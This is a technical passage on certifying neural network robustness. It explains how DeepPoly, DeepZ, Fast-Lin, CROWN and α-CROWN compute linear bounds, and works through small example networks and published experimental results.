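For a weighted sum, both linear constraints are the sum itself, so this transformer loses nothing. The work is in computing the two numbers. To find the lower one, DeepPoly starts from the sum and substitutes repeatedly. If the current expression is v + Σ wj·xj, the next one is

v + Σ [max(wj, 0)·Lj(x) + min(wj, 0)·Uj(x)].

In each term, one of the two factors is zero, so the sign of the coefficient selects the lower or the upper constraint, as in any backward substitution. The same formula with L and U swapped gives the upper numerical bound.

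The constraints on each input variable are constants, namely the lowest and highest values allowed for that pixel. The last substitution therefore performs the concretization and produces a number. This formulation covers ℓ∞ balls and other boxes, but not ℓ2 balls. The analysis may also stop at an earlier layer and substitute the numeric bounds stored there, which saves time but usually gives a looser bound.

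The soundness proof has one part for each kind of transformer. For an unstable ReLU, it uses the following lemma. If l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, then

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The left inequality holds because, as noted earlier, any lower slope between 0 and 1 is valid. For the right inequality, if z is negative, the maximum is 0 and the right side is at least 0. If z is zero or positive, the maximum is z, and multiplying by u − l and cancelling the common term leaves −l·z ≤ −l·u, which holds because −l is positive and z ≤ u. The lemma assumes that z lies between l and u, which the invariant guarantees for every point the element covers.

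Singh and colleagues prove by induction on the number of substitution steps that the computed bounds preserve the invariant. The first expression is the weighted sum, which equals xi. Suppose that after some number of steps the current expression is at most xi at every point that the element covers. The next step replaces xj with a lower bound if wj is positive and with an upper bound if wj is negative. Neither replacement can increase wj·xj, so the next expression is also at most xi. Each step lowers the largest index among the remaining variables, so the process ends after finitely many steps with a constant li, which is at most xi.

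Applying the transformers in order gives a final element that covers every run of the network on inputs from the ball, so the certifier is sound in real arithmetic. For floating-point arithmetic, Singh and colleagues replace the coefficients with small intervals that contain the rounding errors.

### The small network once more

DeepPoly records the following constraints for the network with inputs between −1 and 1. The added variable x13 represents the margin.

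| Variable | Lower constraint | Upper constraint | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] |
| x12 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] |
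| x13 | x11 − x12 | x11 − x12 | [1, 4] |

Both x3 and x4 range over [−2, 2], so the areas for λ = 0 and λ = 1 are equal and DeepPoly uses the flat lines. The lower constraints on x5 and x6 then give x7 ≥ 0. Their upper constraints give

x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2,

which is at most 3. Intervals had put x7 in [0, 4] and Fast-Lin in [−1, 3], so DeepPoly has the better end of each range. Because the lower number is 0, the ReLU fed by x7 is stable, and x9 equals x7 exactly.

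The separate ranges of x11 and x12 still allow a margin of −1, as they did with intervals, because they don't record that both scores depend on x10. DeepPoly therefore adds the assignment x13 = x11 − x12 and substitutes backward. The first substitution gives (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10, which is x9 + 1. Continuing through x7 to the input gives a range of [1, 4], so the proof succeeds. In a network with r classes, DeepPoly adds r − 1 such variables, one for each rival class. They serve the same purpose as the margin row in Fast-Lin.

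The true margin lies in [1, 3], so DeepPoly's lower bound is exact here, while Fast-Lin's was 0.25. This is partly due to the tie-breaking rule. If DeepPoly had chosen λ = 1 for x5 and x6, the lower constraints would have been x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4, and x7 would have had the lower bound x3 + x4 = 2·x1, whose minimum is −2. With x7 in [−2, 3], the area rule would then have chosen the lower line x9 ≥ x7. The margin bound would have been 2·x1 + 1, whose minimum is −1, and the proof would have failed. For x5 and x6, the flat line, the line of slope 1 and Fast-Lin's line of slope 0.5 all leave the same area, 4, below the upper line, but they lead to margin bounds of 1, −1 and 0.25 respectively.

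### DeepZ, a zonotope method equal to Fast-Lin

Singh and colleagues compare DeepPoly mainly with DeepZ, the certifier that *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* introduced a year earlier. DeepZ gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin on fully connected ReLU networks, so for those networks the comparison also applies to Fast-Lin.

DeepZ's abstract elements are zonotopes. DeepZ writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are variables that can take any value between −1 and 1. Each input pixel has its own symbol. Neurons in later layers share these symbols, which is how a zonotope records that the neurons depend on each other. A weighted sum of such expressions has the same form, so affine layers are exact. A neuron's range is its constant plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the weights on its noise symbols.

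At an unstable ReLU with input z, DeepZ adds a new noise symbol e and sets

y = d·z + m + m·e, with d = u/(u − l) and m = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

As e runs from −1 to 1, y runs from d·z to d·(z − l), which are Fast-Lin's two lines. In a zonotope, a neuron's lower and upper lines must be parallel, so DeepZ can't use DeepPoly's pairs of lines. Singh and colleagues found the slope d by minimizing the area of the parallelogram. For a slope λ below d, the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For a slope above d, it is −λ·l·(u − l), which grows with λ. So the slope that Weng and colleagues chose for speed also gives the smallest area among parallel lines.

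DeepZ works forward from the input and Fast-Lin backward from the output, but they multiply the same matrices and add the same error for each unstable neuron. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) states that their bounds are numerically identical. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues report that, at every layer, the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope has exactly the bounds given by Wong and Kolter's dual procedure, which coincides with Fast-Lin. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved the same share of cases and that DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster.

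### Experiments on fully connected networks

Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR10 and discarded those that the network misclassified. They then measured the share of the remaining images for which each certifier proved robustness at a given ε in the ℓ∞ norm. All networks in the following table are fully connected. The last two use sigmoid and tanh activations, which Fast-Lin doesn't support, so only the first five rows compare DeepPoly with Fast-Lin.

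| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR10 FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR10 FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR10 FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST FFNNSigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST FFNNTanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |

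On the ReLU networks, DeepPoly proved robustness for 20 to 23 percentage points more of the images. Each network was tested on at most 100 images, so one point is about one image, and these differences are too large to depend on a few borderline cases. However, they were measured at a single ε. A certifier with slightly tighter bounds can certify many more images if ε is close to the certified radius of most of them, but only a few more if ε is much smaller or larger.

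The CIFAR10 balls, like Fast-Lin's certified radii on CIFAR, are smaller than one brightness step. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step.

Singh and colleagues also counted the unstable neurons in two of the MNIST networks, and DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ at every ε they tested. This helps explain why a modest gain per neuron can lead to a large gain at the output. Tighter bounds in one layer make some neurons in the next layer stable, as with x9 in the small network, and their ReLUs then add no error.

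DeepPoly was also faster than DeepZ on these networks, by factors of up to 4 on MNIST and up to 7 on CIFAR10. On convolutional networks, however, DeepPoly's tighter bounds took longer to compute than DeepZ's.

### Where DeepZ does as well or better

Singh and colleagues' benchmark results contain exceptions to their claim that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors. All the exceptions are on networks trained with DiffAI, which trains networks to have tight bounds in the zonotope domain. The table gives their figures for large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI.

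| Network | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

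DeepZ's lead of 79 to 78 percent amounts to about one image, but DeepZ also proved slightly more images robust than DeepPoly on ConvSmall, a smaller convolutional MNIST network, for ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.12, DeepPoly proved 70 percent and DeepZ only 53 percent. On the CIFAR10 version of ConvSmall, DeepZ was slightly ahead at ε = 0.008 and behind at 0.012.

Such exceptions are possible because a smaller area at each neuron doesn't guarantee a tighter bound at the output. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show this. Let its margin be

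ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.75.

The second ReLU is always on, so the margin equals ReLU(x) − 0.5·x + 0.25, and its true minimum is 0.25, at x = 0. DeepZ and Fast-Lin put the line 0.5·x under the first ReLU, which cancels the term −0.5·x and gives a bound of exactly 0.25. The two areas that DeepPoly compares are equal here, and it uses the flat line, which leaves −0.5·x + 0.25. This expression has a minimum of −0.25, so the proof fails. The line of slope 1 would also have given −0.25.

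*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that one relaxation is rarely strictly tighter than another, and that DeepPoly is not strictly tighter even than interval bounds. The relaxation that gives the better bound therefore depends on the weights, which training changes. DiffAI adjusts the weights to suit zonotopes, which may be why DeepZ does best on these networks, though Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation. Boopathy and colleagues saw something similar when they used Fast-Lin to certify networks trained with interval bounds. Since DeepZ and DeepPoly are both sound, a user can run both and accept a proof from either.

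The difference in running time is larger and more consistent. DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long as DeepZ on the networks in the table, and it was also slower on every ConvSmall network, regardless of how the network was trained. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepZ's representation, which takes better advantage of zero coefficients. Most coefficients in a convolutional layer are zero because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. Later implementations are much faster. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues call DeepPoly one of the most widely used certifiers and run it on a network with 13.6 million neurons.

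### Proving robustness to rotation

An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so DeepPoly can start from it directly. The set of all rotated versions of an image is not a box, so Singh and colleagues first had to enclose it in boxes. They used an MNIST image of a three and a network with 610 hidden neurons, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.001 before the image was rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. Testing angles one by one can't prove robustness over this range, because there are infinitely many. The rotation also uses interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones, so the image changes continuously with the angle.

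For a given range of angles, interval arithmetic on the rotation algorithm gives a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. DeepPoly then tries to prove that the network gives the same class to every image within these limits. If the range is wide, the proof fails for two reasons. First, interval arithmetic overestimates how much each pixel can vary. Second, even the smallest box around the rotated images contains many images that are not rotations of the original, because a box lets each pixel vary independently.

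Singh and colleagues therefore split the angles at two levels. They divide the full range into batches and run DeepPoly once per batch, on a separate box. They also divide each batch into smaller parts, run interval arithmetic on each part, and take the smallest box that contains all the results. The second division makes the box for a batch tighter without adding any runs of DeepPoly. They made four attempts:

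| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for the boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The second attempt failed because a single box for all 110 degrees, though fairly precise thanks to the 10,000 parts, still contained too many images that were not rotations. The third failed because interval arithmetic over a whole half-degree batch was too loose for some batches. Combining the two divisions gave a proof. It is sound because the 220 boxes together contain every image that the allowed changes and rotations can produce, and DeepPoly proved the same class on each box.

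Singh and colleagues believe this was the first proof of robustness to rotations with interpolation. It took eight minutes and covers one image on one small network. Splitting also requires many more runs when several parameters vary at once. With 220 ranges for each of two parameters, such as an angle and a scale, DeepPoly would have to run 48,400 times.

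## CROWN: backward bounds for general activation functions

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN shortly before DeepPoly was published. Like DeepPoly, CROWN drops Fast-Lin's requirement that the bounding lines be parallel. Each neuron can have any lower and upper lines that enclose its activation function between the pre-activation bounds. This allows a better choice of lower line for an unstable ReLU and extends backward substitution to smooth functions such as sigmoid, tanh and arctan.

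### Two coefficient matrices

Fast-Lin needs only one matrix for both bounds because its two lines have the same slope. When the slopes differ, the lower bound multiplies positive coefficients by the lower line's slope and negative ones by the upper line's slope, and the upper bound does the reverse. The two bounds therefore need separate matrices, which Zhang and colleagues call Ω (lower) and Λ (upper).

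Let P(k) and Q(k) be diagonal matrices that contain the lower and upper slopes of the neurons in layer k. For a matrix M, let M⁺ keep only its positive entries and M⁻ only its negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Starting from the identity matrix as both Ω(m) and Λ(m), the recursion is

Ω(k−1) = (Ω(k)W(k))⁺ P(k−1) + (Ω(k)W(k))⁻ Q(k−1),

Λ(k−1) = (Λ(k)W(k))⁺ Q(k−1) + (Λ(k)W(k))⁻ P(k−1).

The input has no activation function, so P(0) and Q(0) are identity matrices. The constants follow the same rule, with each coefficient also multiplying the constant term of the line that its sign selects. Once the recursion reaches the input, each output lies between two linear functions of the input, with coefficients from Ω(0) and Λ(0). Concretizing these functions over an ℓp ball gives numerical bounds. If P and Q both equal Fast-Lin's D, the two formulas reduce to Fast-Lin's single recursion. Zhang and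 colleagues prove that the bounds are sound in real arithmetic by making the same replacement layer after layer.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) explains why this takes more computation. Fast-Lin has one diagonal matrix per layer and uses the same one for all the neurons it bounds. In CROWN, the sign of a coefficient depends on the neuron being bounded, so each of these neurons needs its own diagonal matrix. Unlike Fast-Lin, CROWN also can't reuse one layer's matrix products for the next, because the next layer's weights change the signs and therefore which lines are selected. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a running time of order m²n³.

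### The ReLU rule and its relation to DeepPoly

For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line and chooses the slope of the lower line by the same area criterion as DeepPoly. The two rules differ only when u = −l, in which case CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0. Both methods compute pre-activation bounds by backward substitution from every neuron to the input.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* states that DeepPoly and CROWN give numerically identical bounds despite differences in implementation, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* calls them mathematically identical. The survey *SoK* (2020) says that their rules for the lower slope differ slightly. The survey is right about ties, where the choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the small network that Singh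 and colleagues used to introduce DeepPoly, both first-layer ReLUs are tied. DeepPoly's flat lines prove a margin of at least 1, but CROWN's rule selects the lines of slope 1, which lower the bound to −1, so its proof fails.

Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network because the weights are long decimals. But both rules jump from one line to the other near a tie, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* points out that a minor change in l or u can therefore change the output bounds a lot. Suppose x1 in the small network ranges over [−1, 1.001] instead of [−1, 1]. Then x3 and x4 range over [−2, 2.001], DeepPoly also switches to slope 1, and its bound on the margin drops from 1 to −1, although the true minimum is still 1.

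The equivalence has three further conditions:

- Both methods must start from the same input region. DeepPoly takes any box, while CROWN's formulas are for ℓp balls, so the two regions differ if the box also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.
- Both must bound the margin as a single expression. Zhang and colleagues' main formula subtracts an upper bound on the rival's score from a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and they mention merging the two as an improvement.
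- The network must use ReLUs, because the two methods enclose S-shaped functions in different lines.

Once the lines are chosen, backward substitution need not lose any precision. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, CROWN's bound equals the optimum of a linear program with the same two lines per neuron. The most important condition is that a neuron's lines stay the same whichever later neuron the certifier is bounding. CROWN's ReLU rule meets this condition because the lines depend only on the neuron's own l and u. A tighter bound therefore needs better lines or more of them. For example, α-CROWN optimizes the lower slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with zero optimization steps.

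### Lines for sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. Where a function is concave, its chords lie below the curve and its tangents lie above it. So if l ≥ 0, CROWN uses the chord from l to u as the lower line and a tangent at any point between l and u as the upper line. If u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper line and the tangent is the lower line.

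If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the curve's left end, (l, g(l)), where g is the activation function, and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The slope of the line must equal the slope of the curve at d:

(g(d) − g(l))/(d − l) = g′(d).

This equation has no closed-form solution for these functions, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d lies beyond u, CROWN uses the chord as the upper line. The lower line starts at the right end, (u, g(u)), and touches the curve at a point d ≤ 0 found in the same way. Any error in d must be in the direction that keeps the bound valid. For the upper line, a d slightly too far to the right makes the slope too small, so the line cuts through the curve.

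DeepPoly finds its bounding lines without a search. If l < 0 < u, both lines have slope min(g′(l), g′(u)). The lower line passes through the left end of the curve and the upper line through the right end. The slope of an S-shaped function rises until x = 0 and then falls, so its smallest value on the interval is at one of the ends. The curve therefore climbs at least as fast as the lines between l and u, and it can't cross either of them.

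On [−1, 2], tanh has slope 0.420 at −1 and 0.071 at 2, so DeepPoly uses the smaller slope, 0.071. CROWN's upper line is tangent to the curve at about 0.458, and its lower line at about −0.770. Direct calculation gives the following lines.

| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Upper line | 0.816·z + 0.055 | 0.071·z + 0.823 |
| Lower line | 0.582·z − 0.199 | 0.071·z − 0.691 |
| Gap between the lines at z = −1 | 0.02 | 1.51 |
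| Gap between the lines at z = 2 | 0.72 | 1.51 |
| Area between the lines | 1.11 | 4.54 |

CROWN's lines enclose about a quarter of the area that DeepPoly's do, but CROWN's upper line reaches 1.69 at z = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. DeepPoly's lines stay between tanh(−1) = −0.762 and tanh(2) = 0.964, so DeepPoly can store the exact range without breaking its invariant.

Two networks with one input x in [−1, 2] show the consequences. If the margin is tanh(x) − 0.6·x + 0.5, CROWN's bound equals the true minimum, 0.264, because the slope of its steeper lower line nearly cancels the term −0.6·x, while DeepPoly's bound is −1.25. If the margin is 1 − tanh(x), no other term cancels the slope, so DeepPoly's flatter line gives the exact minimum, 0.036, while CROWN's bound is −0.69.

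### Radii and running times

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on the ReLU networks from the Fast-Lin experiments, with the same 100 images and randomly chosen rival classes, on a single CPU thread. The table gives average certified radii and times per image.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ1 | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.80 s | 3.54 s |
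| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.78 s | 3.79 s |
| MNIST 4×[1024] | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ1 | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 13.2 s | 22.4 s |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.6 s | 21.8 s |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 s | 16.7 s |

The gain hardly depends on the norm, and Zhang and colleagues report that it is larger on larger networks. They also say that running time less than doubles, but their figures show this only on CIFAR, where it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. On MNIST the factor is 2.0 to 2.3.

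These are averages, and CROWN can do worse than Fast-Lin on a particular network, as it does on the small one. CROWN also narrows the gap to the attacks only a little. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack distance from the Fast-Lin experiments is about 13 times CROWN's certified radius on both networks, compared with about 16 times Fast-Lin's. The average CIFAR radius is still less than half of one brightness step.

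On MNIST 3×[1024], CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0258, compared with 0.0243 for the linear program over the triangles. The triangles are tighter than any pair of lines, but the linear program used pre-activation bounds from Fast-Lin, while CROWN computes its own with better lines. Tighter pre-activation bounds can therefore matter more than a tighter relaxation at the last step. CROWN took about 1.4 seconds per image, while the linear program took 53 seconds on a different machine.

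Zhang and colleagues also certified networks with smooth activation functions. On MNIST 3×[1024], the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0212 with sigmoid, 0.0136 with arctan and 0.0118 with tanh. These networks were trained separately, so a smaller radius may reflect a less robust network or looser bounds. Zhang and colleagues report that certification took about 20 percent longer than with ReLU. This is consistent with their results for a CIFAR network with more than 10,000 neurons, which took 50 to 90 seconds per image, but on MNIST certification took 28 to 40 percent longer.

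CROWN can also use parabolas instead of some lines. For example, z(z − l)/(u − l) lies below an unstable ReLU and meets it at l, 0 and u, where a single lower line would leave a gap at one or both ends. If the certifier uses parabolas only where they make the resulting expression convex, gradient descent can find its minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that this usually took a few iterations. But gradient descent approaches the minimum from above, so stopping too early would overstate the margin and make the certificate unsound. Using only lines avoids this risk because the minimum then has an exact formula.

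### From layers to arbitrary computation graphs

The recursion above assumes that each layer feeds only the next one. Many networks have connections that skip layers or operations that multiply computed values together. Researchers used to derive and program the bounds for each such architecture by hand. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this work in the auto_LiRPA software library, presented in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*.

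The library represents a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge passes a result to a later operation. Each type of operation has a function that encloses its output between two linear functions of its inputs. A general procedure then combines these relaxations:

1. Give the output node the coefficient 1 and every other node the coefficient 0.
2. Take a node whose coefficient is final and replace it with its lower or upper linear function, chosen by sign.
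3. Add the resulting coefficients to those of the node's inputs, and the constant to a running total.
4. Put an input node of this operation in the queue only once every later node that uses it has gone through steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when only the network's inputs have coefficients.

Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is sound. The algorithm processes the graph in an order similar to that of backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, but it propagates linear bounds instead of derivatives.

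The waiting rule in step 4 also affects how tight the bound is. In the small network, x10 feeds both x11 and x12, and the margin is x11 − x12. Processing x11 gives x10 the coefficient 1, and processing x12 adds −1, so the total is 0 when the procedure reaches x10, and the relaxation of x10 has no effect. A procedure that passed each contribution back separately would use the lower line of x10 for the contribution from x11 and the upper line for the one from x12. With DeepPoly's lines, the bound on the margin would then be 0 instead of 1, and the proof would fail.

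Li and colleagues describe the current form of the algorithm in their 2026 tutorial. If a node has coefficient matrix A and its operation has lower and upper coefficients A_l and A_u with respect to one input, the pass adds A⁺A_l + A⁻A_u to that input's coefficients. This is the rule for Ω, applied to any operation. The supported operations include division, sine, maximum, softmax and the multiplication of two computed values. For a product xy with x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, the inequality (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the lower plane

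xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The upper limits of x and y give a second lower plane, and any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound, as with the two lower edges of the ReLU triangle. The library can also add nodes that compute the network's derivatives and bound those derivatives by the same procedure.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues, but nonlinear operations need pre-activation bounds first. Of the simple ways to get these, running the whole procedure for each node that needs bounds gives the tightest results. Xu and colleagues also offer combinations that need less computation. One of them, known as CROWN-IBP on networks of consecutive layers, takes the pre-activation bounds from interval bound propagation and runs the backward pass only for the output. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training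 with Tight Convex Relaxations* reports that CROWN-IBP is usually more precise than interval bound propagation and less precise than full CROWN, though neither ordering is guaranteed.

Xu and colleagues used this combination to train networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For a seven-layer convolutional network, 66.62 percent of test images lacked a proof of correct classification, compared with 69.56 percent when the network was trained on interval bounds alone. They also treated the training loss as the output node, so that each pass bounds one number instead of one margin per class. This made training practical on a dataset with 200 classes, though it took roughly 3 to 5 times as long as ordinary training.

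The same library can handle sets of inputs that aren't balls. Xu and colleagues certified classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive, allowing an attacker to replace up to six words with synonyms. The linear bound is a sum with one term per word, so they find its minimum by dynamic programming, choosing for each word whether to keep it or switch to its worst synonym. On an ordinarily trained Transformer with 82.0 percent accuracy, interval bounds certified only 0.6 percent of the test sentences, even with one replacement. A combination of forward and backward linear bounds certified 65.0 percent with one replacement and 38.7 percent with six. On an ordinarily trained LSTM, an older type of language network, the same combination certified none of the test sentences.

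## α-CROWN: choosing the lower lines by gradient ascent

Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN all set the lower slope of an unstable ReLU using only the neuron's pre-activation bounds, l and u. Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, α-CROWN instead uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the highest lower bound on the margin.

A network with one input x in [−1, 1] shows how much the choice can matter. Let its margin be

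f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5.

Up to a constant, this is the network on which DeepZ did better than DeepPoly. It simplifies to ReLU(x) − 0.5·x, or 0.5·|x|. With the lower line αx in place of ReLU(x), the bound becomes (α − 0.5)·x, whose minimum over the interval is

−|α − 0.5|.

Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 gives the true minimum, 0, while DeepPoly's slope of 0 and CROWN's slope of 1 both give −0.5. On the small network of Singh and colleagues, DeepPoly's bound was tighter than Fast-Lin's, so neither of the two is always tighter.

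No rule based on l and u alone can always find the best slope. If the margin were ReLU(x) − 0.9·x, the bound would be −|α − 0.9| and the best slope would be 0.9, although l and u would still be −1 and 1. DeepPoly would get a bound of −0.9, Fast-Lin −0.4 and CROWN −0.1. A search over α finds 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second because it maximizes the bound directly.

### The search for better slopes

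Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, tuned the slopes this way under the name "optimized LiRPA", where LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. Later papers call the method α-CROWN. For any given slopes, backward substitution produces a linear function L(x, α) that lies below the margin on the whole ball. The certifier looks for

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every slope between 0 and 1.

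The formula in *Fast and Complete* also takes a minimum over α, which would select the loosest bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) uses a maximum over α instead. Concretization solves the inner minimum exactly, so only the slopes remain to be found.

Backward substitution consists of multiplications, additions and choices by sign, so standard machine-learning software can differentiate the resulting bound with respect to every slope. For a first-layer neuron, the derivative in the final backward pass is w times the neuron's input at x*, where w is the neuron's coefficient and x* is the network input that minimizes L. The coefficient w is positive because only positive coefficients select the lower line. A smaller slope therefore raises the bound if the neuron's input at x* is negative, and a larger slope raises it if that input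 is positive. In the example with α = 1, L is 0.5·x, so x* = −1 and the derivative is −1.

LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, runs the search as follows:

1. Run CROWN with its usual rule and take its slopes as starting values.
2. With the current slopes, compute the pre-activation bounds and then the output bound.
3. Move every slope a step in the direction that raises the output bound.
4. Set any slope that has fallen below 0 to 0, and any that has risen above 1 to 1.
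5. Shrink the step size and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 4 makes this "projected" gradient ascent. In the example, a step of size 0.5 moves α from 1 straight to 0.5. Steps of size 0.3 would move it to 0.7, then 0.4, then back to 0.7, giving bounds of −0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. Shrinking the steps stops the slope from jumping back and forth across the best value.

Gradient ascent also fixes the failure that CROWN's tie-breaking caused on the small network. Let b be the slope of the lower lines for x5 and x6, and c the slope of the lower line for x9. With CROWN's range of [−2, 3] for x7, the bound on the margin is 1 − 2bc. CROWN sets b = c = 1, which gives a bound of −1. At these slopes the derivative with respect to c is −2, so one step with a step size of 0.5 lowers c to 0 and raises the bound to 1, the true minimum.

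### Separate slopes for each bound

The best slope for a neuron depends on the quantity that the certifier is bounding. On [−1, 1], the functions ReLU(x), ReLU(x) − 0.5·x and ReLU(x) − x all have a minimum of 0. Backward substitution finds this minimum only with a slope of 0 for the first function, 0.5 for the second and 1 for the third. If all three were neurons in the next layer, a shared slope would leave at least two of them with loose lower bounds.

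Luna therefore indexes its slopes by two layers, the one that contains the ReLU and the one where the backward pass began. A network with ten ReLU layers has up to 55 such pairs. Luna also tunes the upper and lower output bounds in separate runs, each with its own slopes. The upper output bound depends on α even though the upper line of a ReLU never changes, because the bound uses the lower line of any neuron with a negative coefficient.

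Gradient ascent updates all these slopes together. The objective includes only the output bound, but that bound depends on the pre-activation bounds, which depend on the slopes used in their own backward passes. The gradient therefore reaches the slopes used to compute every hidden bound. LeCates and Wu considered rewarding tight hidden bounds directly but decided against it, because this goal can conflict with tightening the output bound, and someone would have to choose how to weight the two for each network.

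Other activation functions need different limits on the slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* extends the method to PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number a instead of replacing them with zero. For 0 < a < 1, a flat line at zero would lie above the function at negative inputs, so ReLU's range of slopes would be unsound. The search instead covers slopes from a to 1, all of which are valid. For S-shaped functions such as sigmoid, the upper line can usually vary too, so each neuron needs a second parameter. Luna can bound sigmoid networks with CROWN's fixed lines but doesn't yet tune those lines.

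### Why the search can stop at any time

Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, because the problem is not convex and the search can end at a local optimum. In practice, it also stops after a set number of steps. The pre-activation and output bounds are still sound at every step, because the slopes always stay between 0 and 1. The proof is therefore complete as soon as the margin bound becomes positive, even if the slopes could be improved further.

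α-CROWN computes the minimum over inputs exactly and searches only for the best lower bound, so stopping the search early can only understate the margin. With CROWN's parabolas, stopping early could overstate it. Xu and colleagues therefore stop α-CROWN's search as soon as the bound is positive or no longer improves.

Bounds from different gradient steps each hold for every allowed input, so a certifier can also combine them by keeping the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound found for each neuron. This guarantee assumes exact real arithmetic. LeCates and Wu state that Luna, like other leading tools, uses floating-point arithmetic and is sound only up to rounding error.

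### Reaching and passing the linear program

The lower slopes are also the free variables in Wong and Kolter's dual. Xu and colleagues use this correspondence to show that, if the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the linear program over the triangles. That optimum can be far from the true value, as Weng and colleagues found by comparing it with an exact solver's results on small MNIST networks.

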